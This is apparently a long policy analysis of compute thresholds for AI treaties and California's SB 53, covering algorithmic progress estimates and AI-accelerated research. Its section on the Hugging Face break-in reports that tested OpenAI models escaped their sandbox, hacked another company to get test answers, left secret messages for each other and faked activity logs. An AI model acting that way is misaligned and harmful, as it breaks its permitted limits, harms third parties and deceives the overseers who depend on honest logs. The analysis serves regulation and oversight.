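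The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates maximin with a choice between two options. One pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. Under maximin, someone who doesn't know the odds should take the second because its worst outcome is less bad. Gardiner follows John Rawls in limiting the rule to cases where nobody has reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and the chooser cares little about the gains that caution gives up. He adds that the feared outcome must be realistic.

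Sunstein doubts that real policies often meet the condition about gains. In *‘We simply do not know’* (2024), he argues that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also deprive society of extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Each further precaution may also require giving up more than the last. Another difficulty is that a government following maximin would lower its compute threshold *x* to the smallest *d* it considered realistic, so people would argue about whether a danger counts as realistic instead of how likely it is.

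Sunstein also describes breakeven analysis, which needs less information than a full bell curve and suits cases where experts disagree. If *a* = 9*b*, the parties should lower any threshold that has more than a 10 per cent chance of permitting dangerous training. If the experts can agree only that the chance is between 15 and 40 per cent, the parties should still lower the threshold, since even the lowest estimate is above 10 per cent. If the range were 5 to 40 per cent, they would need better evidence.

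The largest estimate of *b* comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. His analogy is a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to risk surgery, rather than MIRI's driver in fog. Waiting isn't safe for the patient, and Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence, if it went well, could raise this to 1,400. On those numbers, launching it immediately lengthens the average life unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97 per cent. If the gain were only 20 years, the cut-off would be 33 per cent.

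The 97 per cent figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. It also leaves out future generations, whose loss would make *a* far larger. And it compares launching now with never launching, while a strict threshold might only cause a delay. When Bostrom assumes that safety improves with time, he often finds that waiting some years is best. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not defend its focus on existing people as the correct moral view. He also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. Even so, the argument shows that *b* could be large, and the drafters of a treaty that assumes otherwise should explain why.

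### When each step down costs more

The model assumes that each tenfold cut in the limit adds the same loss from strictness. In practice, the loss per cut probably rises as the limit reaches universities and ordinary firms. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compared the compute needed for harmful uses of small models with the compute used in typical academic and business work. It found that thresholds low enough to block the harmful uses would significantly disrupt that work.

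The best threshold can fall less if the loss from strictness grows as the threshold gets lower. Suppose that strictness causes a loss of *b* for each power of ten above 10^25, 3*b* between 10^24 and 10^25, and 9*b* below that, while the loss from a permissive error is still 9*b*. The best threshold at signing is then 10^25 instead of 5 x 10^24. After the same three years of progress and growing uncertainty, it is 10^24, a tenfold fall, whereas holding permitted capability constant would take a 27-fold fall. A schedule that cut the threshold to a third every year would by then be too strict, which is an argument for giving any scheduled fall a floor.

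A strict threshold can also defeat its own purpose if inspectors can't keep up. Suppose they can examine 200 training runs a year, and the number of runs above the threshold grows as follows.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Runs covered | Share that 200 inspections can cover |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 100 | 100% |
| 10^24 | 500 | 40% |
| 10^23 | 2,500 | 8% |

If inspectors chose runs at random, they would be certain to inspect a dangerous run of 2 x 10^25 FLOP under the highest threshold but would have only an 8 per cent chance of inspecting it under the lowest. A dangerous run of 5 x 10^24 FLOP would fall below the highest threshold. Its chance of inspection would be 40 per cent with a threshold of 10^24 and 8 per cent with one of 10^23. Lowering the threshold from 10^24 to 10^23 would therefore make both runs less likely to be inspected.

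Mendeloff (1981) raised a similar worry in *Does Overregulation Cause Underregulation?*, arguing that American agencies set such strict limits on a few toxic substances that they never regulated the rest. Strict rules needed more evidence and provoked more lawsuits. The Environmental Protection Agency had regulated only four hazardous air pollutants by then, while 36 other chemicals remained under study. Mendeloff thought that five new standards a year, each cutting exposure by half, would probably achieve more for the money than one that cut it by 95 per cent. He called his conceptual argument strong but the evidence for it much weaker.

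But inspectors can start with the largest runs instead of choosing at random. With 200 inspections, they could examine all 100 runs above 10^25 FLOP and then 100 of the 400 between 10^24 and 10^25, whether the threshold was 10^24 or 10^23. The lower threshold would not reduce coverage of large runs, and it would add reports on 2,000 smaller ones.

This reply is convincing as long as reports take little effort to process and developers are roughly honest about size. If processing a report took a fiftieth of the effort of an inspection, 2,500 reports would use up 50 inspections and leave 150, still enough for every run above 10^25 FLOP. If it took a twentieth, only 75 inspections would remain, and some of the largest runs would go unexamined. Starting with the largest runs also fails if the danger lies in small specialised models, or if developers understate their compute to move down the queue.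 Overload is a reason to give inspectors a clear order of priority and enough staff, and a reason to raise the threshold only if the parties won't do either.

### Different answers for bans and monitoring

Registering a training run is such a small burden that the duty to register can sensibly start at a far lower threshold than a ban. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that what it calls process regulation, such as requiring developers to tell the government that a system exists, often has a negligible downside, whereas rules that prevent developers from using certain models in certain ways need a careful weighing of harms and benefits. If failing to register a dangerous run were 99 times worse than registering a harmless one, the best registration threshold in the example would be the 1st percentile of *d*, about 23.7. That is roughly a tenth of the compute at 24.7, the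 threshold for a ban with a nine-to-one ratio.

Inspections are different because they are easy to carry out for the first hundred runs but become much harder once staff run short. Heim and Koessler observe that a threshold below the frontier gives a wide margin of safety but is also the most likely to burden companies and regulators needlessly. A treaty could let the registration threshold fall automatically while fixing the number of inspections and assigning them to the largest runs.

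For a ban, both kinds of error do great harm, and the case for lowering the threshold automatically depends more on how harmful one is relative to the other. A ban with a low threshold is also harder to enforce. MIRI points out that 100,000 chips doing a 10^26 FLOP run are much easier to notice than 1,000 chips doing a 10^24 FLOP run, although it gives this little weight in its draft.

Monitoring can justify a looser threshold, because it shows the parties what models below the threshold can do. Suppose that after three years, tests had narrowed the standard deviation of *d* to 0.5, when without them it would have grown to 1.32. With the same threefold yearly progress, the best threshold would be about 10^23.9 FLOP, eleven times the 10^22.9 calculated earlier. A government that wants a looser threshold therefore has a reason to support monitoring of the models below it.

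### The costs come from outside the model

Nobody has measured *a* or *b*. The parties can use the formula to organise their disagreement, but they have to supply their own estimates of these losses and their own beliefs about *d*.

The proposed thresholds don't reveal these inputs either. Someone who shared the beliefs in the example and chose a ban at 10^24 FLOP, as the MIRI draft does, would be treating permissive errors as about 43 times as bad as strict ones. Choosing 10^27 with the same beliefs, as *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* do, would mean treating strict errors as about five times as bad as permissive ones. More likely, the drafters disagree about *d*. With a nine-to-one ratio, a ban at 10^27 would make sense if the most likely danger point were about 2 x 10^28 FLOP. Negotiators could waste a lot of time arguing about values when they actually disagree about how much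 compute is dangerous, or the other way round.

More elaborate models have the same limitation. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) asks whether a company can keep its monthly chance of catastrophe below a ceiling without delaying any milestone by more than a year. In its numerical scenario, safety research has to make the final model about 57 times less dangerous, which takes 17 of the 30 available months if all the company's compute goes to safety. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both limits. Gan derives the assumed productivity by fitting the model to the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose worked example gives a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe if development proceeds at full speed.

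Gan finds that doing safety research first could cut that 75 per cent to 8 per cent, while giving up 13 per cent of the value of five years' services to customers. Estimating *a* and *b* would require figures like these, but a reader who rejects the 75 per cent has little reason to accept the rest. The analysis is still relevant to the threshold because it shows that the time gained by strictness is worth much less if safety researchers use it poorly.

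### Who gains by stalling

The default also affects how long a deadlock lasts. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas and the Status Quo*, studied votes in which rejecting a proposal triggers a fallback already set by law, such as last year's budget or no budget at all. People who like the fallback can safely reject proposals. Callander and Martin (2017), in *Dynamic Policymaking with Decay*, added that policies fit the world less well over time. In *Policy Decay and Political Competition* (2025), they argue that this decay gives whoever makes proposals more leverage and gives the opposition a reason to obstruct. They were writing about legislatures, but parties to a treaty also bargain with a fallback in place.

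Suppose one government wants a threshold of 10^23 FLOP, its rival wants 10^25, and each has a veto. If the threshold stays fixed at 10^25, the rival gains by refusing every cut, and gains more as training methods improve. If the threshold falls automatically, the stricter government can stall until the threshold reaches 10^23. If it rises on a schedule, the rival benefits from delay until the threshold passes the highest level it wants. If the limit is set to lapse, a government that wants no limit only has to wait.

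A default that neither side likes can push them towards a deal. If the threshold kept falling to 10^22, both governments would prefer 10^23 and could agree on it. The prospect of a lapse could also push them to agree if both wanted some limit. But the rival might leave the treaty before the threshold fell that far, so a drafter who uses a harsh default to force agreement also has to make leaving unattractive.

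## Measurements of how fast a fixed threshold loosens

The falling schedule in the previous example did well because it matched the assumed rate of algorithmic progress, a threefold gain each year. Published estimates of the real rate range from about twofold to sixtyfold a year. The compute needed for a given capability would take more than six years to fall by a factor of 100 at the lowest rate, and a little over thirteen months at the highest.

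### Threefold a year, from 2012 to 2023

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They measured capability by loss and assumed that it follows this equation:

*L* = *E* + *A* / (*pN*)^α + *B* / (*qD*)^β

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of training data, and *E* is the error that remains however large the model gets. The factors *p* and *q* measure how efficiently a model uses its parameters and its data, and the other letters are constants. The researchers assumed that *p* and *q* grow exponentially with the calendar year and fitted the growth rates to the losses in their dataset. Since training compute is roughly 6*ND*, the two growth rates add up to the growth rate of efficiency. They estimated that the compute needed for a given loss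 halves about every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold gain each year (interval 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold), which people usually round to three.

The equation assumes that all developers have equally good methods on any given date. Parker Whitfill objected that developers with better methods may also choose to train larger models, in which case the statistics cannot separate the effect of better methods from the effect of size. Ho conceded in 2026, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, that this bias could make the estimate too high or too low, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. In that extreme case, efficiency would improve by about 13 per cent a year, and a hundredfold gain would take nearly forty years.

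The 2024 study is also dated, because its data end in 2023 and it covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers have since put far more effort into post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and reason through problems.

### Up to sixtyfold for catching up

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used newer models, from 2023 to 2025, and a simpler method. It combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Intelligence Index, a capability measure from the firm Artificial Analysis. For each score level, it drew a line through the models that had reached that level with less compute than any before them, to see how fast the compute required fell.

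The median line fell 16-fold a year. An average that weighted each score level subjectively was about 60-fold, meaning the compute requirement halved every two months. The longer version of the post shows falls of 16- to 26-fold a year at scores of 30, 35 and 40. MIRI forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, lower than its headline figure, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

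Trend lines like these are based on very few models. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extending that single comparison over a year would imply a 244 million-fold improvement in efficiency. Some of the measured gain may also be illusory, because developers increasingly tune their models for popular tests, and test questions leak into training data. Newer models also use more compute when answering, so part of the apparent gain in training efficiency comes from developers moving computation from training to answering.

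### Why the figures differ

Part of the spread comes from the choice of statistical method. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put the scores from many standard tests on a single scale. Its main method gave sixfold progress a year, a different regression gave twentyfold, and direct comparison of models gave about tenfold. Ho lists all three results and offers a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50, but says his estimate might change from day to day.

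The choice of measure matters too. Loss stays consistent over long periods, but regulators can't tell from a lower loss which skills a model has gained. Benchmark scores are more closely tied to the skills that might be dangerous, but they saturate within a few years, and developers have a commercial reason to inflate them.

A bigger difference is between catching up and advancing the frontier. MIRI measured how fast the compute needed to reproduce an existing ability falls. One way to reduce it is distillation, in which developers train a small model on the answers of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the compute. But the 3 per cent leaves out the compute that went into the teacher, and distillation doesn't give developers a way to surpass the best teacher available.

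For a treaty, the right rate therefore depends on whether a model with the dangerous ability already exists. If a company had trained one with 10^26 FLOP before the treaty took effect, others could train their models on its answers, and the compute needed to match it might fall at something like MIRI's rate. If no model had the ability and nobody could lawfully train above the threshold, developers would have no such answers to train on. Progress would depend on new methods and better data, and would probably be slower. Parties that sign before any model is dangerous can expect a fixed threshold to loosen more slowly than parties that sign later.

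Data may account for more of the gain than algorithms do. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, and tenfold progress a year would make the later model a million times as efficient. In an Epoch AI essay, Ho finds that hard to believe of two fairly similar designs and attributes most recent progress to better data. Developers used to train on raw web pages, but now they filter those pages, write synthetic examples for particular tasks, and spend billions of dollars on data. A treaty that restricted research on algorithms but not the data trade could miss the main cause of a loosening threshold. The MIRI draft would also limit improvements in data quality, but only to some extent.

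### Gains that appear only in large runs

All these estimates treat an efficiency gain as a single number. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical method that doubles efficiency in a run of 10^15 FLOP but multiplies it by 1,000 in a run of 10^25 FLOP. If real methods behave this way, small and large runs gain very different amounts from the same invention.

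In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern by replacing a small transformer's modern components with older ones and measuring how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Together, all the changes since the LSTM, the design that transformers replaced, improved efficiency 7.9-fold, less than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

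They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, from about 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 x 10^16. Extrapolating the trend to 1.3 x 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023, gives a 352-fold advantage. The "Chinchilla" rule of using more data relative to the size of the model contributed another 3.7-fold, and the remaining innovations contributed 2.6-fold. The total gain is about 3,360-fold in eleven years, or 2.1-fold a year. The transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale.

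The experiments were very small, using at most about 10^18 FLOP, and less than 10^17 for the LSTMs, so the result for 2023 extrapolates a trend across five powers of ten. The study did not test improvements in data, and it leaves out post-training and everything after 2023. It explains the older threefold estimate better than it does recent progress. Ho notes that capabilities rose over the past year without much growth in training compute, which suggests that better data drove the gains.

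Even so, the finding changes what we should expect a fixed threshold to do. Much of the past gain came from methods that researchers had already invented and that helped more as compute budgets grew. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same efficient design. The series appears to improve by 63 per cent a year compared with LSTMs, but it doesn't improve at all compared with ordinary transformers of equal size. A cap on training compute would end gains of that kind, and it might also keep researchers from noticing methods that look unimpressive in small tests. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation* gives less reason for hope about caps, but it did not examine how much each invention would have helped under one.

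Developers under the cap would keep the algorithmic gains that already work below it. At a limit of 10^24 FLOP, well above 1.3 x 10^22, they would get the full benefit of the transformer and the Chinchilla rule. Smaller runs benefit less. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of algorithmic progress brought perhaps a 20-fold gain at 10^16 FLOP, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware. If that pattern continued, a monitoring threshold would loosen more slowly than a ban set a hundred times higher, and could be lowered more gradually. Distillation has the opposite effect, because it helps small models most.

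### From yearly rates to treaty time

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP today and a treaty bans training above 10^24. The table shows how long until a run at the limit could reach that capability.

| Estimate | Basis | Yearly fall in compute needed | Years from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss, from scaled-up experiments | 2.1-fold | 6.2 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Loss, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 4.2 |
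| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined benchmark scores | 6-fold | 2.6 |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | Judgment, including post-training | 10-fold | 2.0 |
| MIRI, median | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16-fold | 1.7 |
| MIRI, weighted average | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 60-fold | 1.1 |

The MIRI draft schedules a review conference every three years. Under the threefold estimate, the first conference would take place about a year before the limit failed. Under the last four estimates in the table, the limit would fail before the first conference.

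A schedule that suits one rate of progress can leave the threshold far too loose or too strict under another. If the threshold drops to a third each year while methods improve sixtyfold, then after two years the threshold has fallen 9-fold, but the compute needed for a given result has fallen 3,600-fold. A run at the limit could do what once took 400 times the original threshold. If the threshold were instead cut sixtyfold each year and methods improved only threefold, after two years the limit would be 400 times too strict, at 2.8 x 10^20 FLOP. A single A100 chip, of the kind Heim and Koessler used in their estimate, could exceed it in eleven days.

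Slow schedules are much safer than fast ones. If errors are measured in powers of ten, and being too strict counts the same as being too permissive, a falling threshold stays closer to constant permitted capability than a frozen one as long as the factor by which it is cut each year is smaller than the square of the factor by which methods actually improve. A threshold cut to a third each year therefore does better than a frozen one if methods improve by more than 1.7-fold a year, which is below every estimate in the table. A threshold cut to a sixtieth does better only if they improve by more than 7.7-fold. The case for falling schedules is stronger if permissive errors do more harm than strict ones.

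Uncertainty about the rate also matters more than it did in the earlier model. Ho's interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.55 powers of ten a year around a tenfold annual gain. If the true rate is constant but unknown, the error grows to 1.6 powers of ten after three years. With the same starting beliefs as before, and permissive errors nine times as harmful, the best threshold would fall from 5 x 10^24 FLOP to about 3.5 x 10^20. Inspectors could hardly enforce a limit that one chip can exceed in two weeks. If progress is anywhere near that fast, no schedule of adjustments will keep the threshold workable, and the parties will have to slow the research itself.

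### When AI systems do the research

The historical rate may be a poor guide to the future rate. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that several measures of capability sped up in 2024, around the time developers released the first reasoning models. A working research ban would lower the rate, but nobody has tried one. A cap on compute might also lower it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) puts algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year and models the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. In the model, halving the growth of compute, including compute for experiments, halves the growth in task length.

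AI systems that do AI research make a fixed threshold loosen faster. The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. METR staff reviewed Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees.

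METR concluded that Anthropic's models have improved on well-specified tasks about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. It based this on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Scores on that index rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

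Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that capability depends on training compute multiplied by efficiency. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency has to supply all the extra growth, and she estimates that it must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before to double the pace of capability progress. If efficiency previously improved threefold a year, it would now have to improve 3^2.5 to 3^3, or 16- to 27-fold, a year. The compute needed for a given capability would then fall from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP in 17 to 20 months instead of more than four years. The estimate is for one company, and no treaty limited its training runs.

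How much a treaty could slow AI-driven research depends on what limits that research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic probably expanded its computing for experiments as AI made its researchers more productive, and that AI therefore accounts for less than half of the acceleration. In one model he uses, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Ten times the labour would make progress about 3.5 times as fast, but ten times as much of both would make it ten times as fast. He favours rules that restrict research compute. A training threshold doesn't do that, because a company can run thousands of small experiments that each stay below the threshold.

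The threshold may still limit how much the research achieves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to exploit them. Under a fixed limit, automated research would then produce a burst of progress followed by a stop. If the gains come from better data, progress might never stop. Barnett adds that a model able to automate AI research could drive rapid progress just by running, without new training. He considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse.

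Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, that it could not describe publicly. METR says it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the analysis behind this finding was also redacted.

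So at least one company has the figure that a treaty's technical body would most want, but treats it as a trade secret. The secrecy has some justification, since details of how to train more efficiently would help others do more below the threshold. Public data can also lag. Mowshowitz notes that the released models alone are compatible with a single jump, and that the sustained acceleration appears only when the internal models are included. A clause that ties the threshold to measured progress would therefore need inspectors who have access to unreleased models and a duty to keep what they learn secret.

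Companies may be late to recognise the change themselves. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### The missing starting point

These studies all measure how fast a compute requirement falls, but none measures how much compute a dangerous model would require, so the 10^26 FLOP in the table is an assumption.

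MIRI calls its own limit of 10^24 FLOP a gamble. It thinks solid predictions of the danger point might become possible if a halt had visibly stopped progress in algorithms and data. Until then, a tenfold error in estimating the danger point changes how long a fixed limit stays safe by about two years if progress is threefold a year, and by less than seven months if it is sixtyfold.

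## Cases of powerful models below the legal threshold

Some laws already apply above a fixed compute threshold, so we can see which models they miss. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the most informative case. It took effect on 1 January 2026 with a threshold of 10^26 operations, the same as in the American executive order of 2023.

### What SB 53 requires

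California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. A company that has trained or started training such a model is a "frontier developer", and it has extra duties if its yearly revenue is more than $500 million.

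These larger developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a frontier model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The law doesn't ban any training or require approval, so the 10^26 threshold triggers only light monitoring.

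*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy and treats which companies to cover as a question California still has to work out. Setting the threshold too high works against that purpose, because the state loses the evidence that could reveal the mistake. The law doesn't make up for this elsewhere. A release report must list a model's supported languages and intended uses but need not give its training compute, so an outsider can't tell from the report whether the model is above the threshold.

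### A frozen number with a yearly review

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can check this. The department can only advise, so the threshold stays at 10^26 until the Legislature passes a bill to change it. Most treaty drafts have the same kind of frozen default.

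Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, notes that California bills usually take effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote for an urgency clause. So even with one legislature and no rival government holding a veto, a change recommended on the first due date and enacted during 2027 would normally apply only from January 2028. If training efficiency triples each year, a run at the threshold would by then achieve what took 9 x 10^26 operations when the law took effect.

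Late changes to the bill removed a quicker procedure, the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition by regulation, according to a September 2025 analysis for the California State Assembly. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* contains the text of an earlier bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have let a state agency reset the compute threshold, with the old definition continuing if the agency had not acted by January 2027. It also used a $10 million cost test for fine-tuned models, and that figure would have risen automatically with inflation every year, while any change to the compute threshold would have needed an agency decision. One likely reason for the difference is that inflation has an accepted official index and algorithmic progress does not.

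### Why the Hugging Face break-in was not reportable

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said that its own models were responsible. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the open internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face in search of the test answers. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released.

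At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told state legislators that the event "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Under SB 53, the model has to exceed the compute threshold of 10^26, and the event has to fit one of four kinds of critical safety incident. Snow could have been referring to either test.

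| Test in SB 53 | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|
| Model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Not public |
| Incident type 1: access to, or theft or alteration of, the model's weights, causing death or injury | No |
| Incident type 2: catastrophic harm, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | No |
| Incident type 3: loss of control causing death or injury | No, since nobody was hurt |
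| Incident type 4: the model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Doubtful |

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) assessed the event against these definitions soon after it happened. They ruled out the first three types because each requires actual harm on a scale that had not occurred, and focused mainly on the deception clause. In July they could not tell whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's later investigation strengthened the case for deception by finding that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs.

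The deception clause also exempts evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reads this as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading fits the text better, since OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking, and hacking on command is different from deceiving the developer. Arnold and Llerena think the hardest condition to meet is the increase in catastrophic risk, because an intrusion with limited financial damage and no injuries falls far short of 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage.

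The definition of harm is therefore enough to explain the state's answer, if the deception clause is read strictly. The agency's spokesperson also told Mission Local that lawmakers did not mean SB 53 to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies, a reason based on the kind of event rather than the size of the model.

It is unknown whether the compute threshold would also have excluded the event. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, has since said that relying on 10^26 alone left the incident outside the rules, but he acknowledges that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training figures. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told the August hearing it was "no secret" that no frontier company met the law's thresholds when it passed. Mission Local takes her to mean the thresholds for incident reports. If she meant compute, her remark is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate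 of 5 x 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, which came out before the law passed.

A lower compute threshold would probably not have changed much about the break-in. The same definition of harm would have applied at 10^25, and developers have to report an incident only after they discover it. The duties that apply before then mostly let the company choose its own safeguards. The break-in therefore does not prove that 10^26 was too high.

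Still, the compute test is harsher than the harm test when it does apply, because no amount of damage can bring a model below the threshold under the reporting requirement, while a serious enough event will meet the definition of harm. If a model trained with 9 x 10^25 operations caused $2 billion of damage, SB 53 would only encourage its developer to report it. Arnold and Llerena point out that New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically.

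### Proposals that leave the number alone

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California on 21 August to strengthen it. According to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, the proposal would require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI's definition of a serious incident covers conduct that could get past another party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. The definition does not require anyone to be hurt, and it would clearly cover the Hugging Face break-in.

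OpenAI's request concerns the kind of harm and the stage of development. It does not include a new compute threshold, so models below 10^26 operations would stay exempt. Extending the law to training would also require a change in wording, because SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Under a literal reading, a model planned at 3 x 10^26 would not count until a third of the way through its training run. An amendment would have to use the planned total, as the law already does when it defines a frontier developer.

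Newsom ordered a wider review in September, separate from the Department of Technology's yearly one, and the result came out on 18 November. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the main recommendations: baseline standards set by the state, independent testing throughout training and deployment, wider incident reporting, and authority to order an emergency shutdown. The state would also be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor.

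Some of the announcement's recommendations would make the 10^26 threshold matter less, though none proposes a new compute number and the announcement does not discuss whether 10^26 is adequate on its own. The baseline standards would bind "all AI companies", and a cap on recursive self-improvement would target research that need not involve any single large run. In 2024 Newsom criticised SB 1047 for focusing on the largest models, which he said could give the public "a false sense of security", but the law he signed a year later applies only to models above 10^26.

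*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with the Legislature on the recommendations from January. Arnold and Llerena would also give regulators a narrow power to revise the reporting rules themselves. That would restore some of the flexibility lawmakers removed from SB 53 before passing it, but it would apply to the definition of an incident rather than the compute threshold.

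### Leading Claude models under 10^26

The clearest evidence about the threshold's value is McCandlish's statement on 4 December 2026 that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP, some with considerably less. The models below 10^26 FLOP included some that advanced the frontier of AI capability. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the statement, adds that he attributed many recent gains to better algorithms. He expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research, even if training runs don't grow much.

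Some of the Claude models below the threshold were at the frontier. This matters more than the fact that most Claude models were below it, since a developer releases small, cheap models alongside its best ones. For those frontier-level models, SB 53 would not require Anthropic to publish a release report or tell the state about an incident, although it could do both voluntarily. Training one model above 10^26 makes a company a frontier developer, but these duties apply only to its models above that threshold, so its most capable model could be exempt from them.

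McCandlish gave no totals for individual models and did not explain how he counted, which matters for models near the 10^26 threshold. Suppose a developer spends 7 x 10^25 operations on the original training run and 5 x 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The original run alone is below the threshold, but SB 53 counts both, and the total of 1.2 x 10^26 is above it. The method is less likely to matter for models well below 10^26. The law also doesn't mention the compute used for a larger model whose answers a developer uses to train a smaller one, so two companies could follow the statute and report very different totals for similar models.

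Even with those gaps, the statement shows that a fixed threshold did not do what lawmakers intended. SB 53's preamble calls for legislation that tracks the frontier while sparing smaller companies behind it, but within a year of the law taking effect, its threshold was missing some frontier models. The number had been in circulation since 2023, and the Legislature adopted it in 2025 with no way to change it except by passing another law.

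A fixed threshold also fails unevenly, because it covers developers who rely on scale and misses those with the best methods, who may be the ones regulators most need to hear from. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 was well over 10^26 in 2025, while some of the stronger Claude models of 2026 were under it. McCandlish thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors and accepts that a lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most of them. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold one-tenth as high for large developers.

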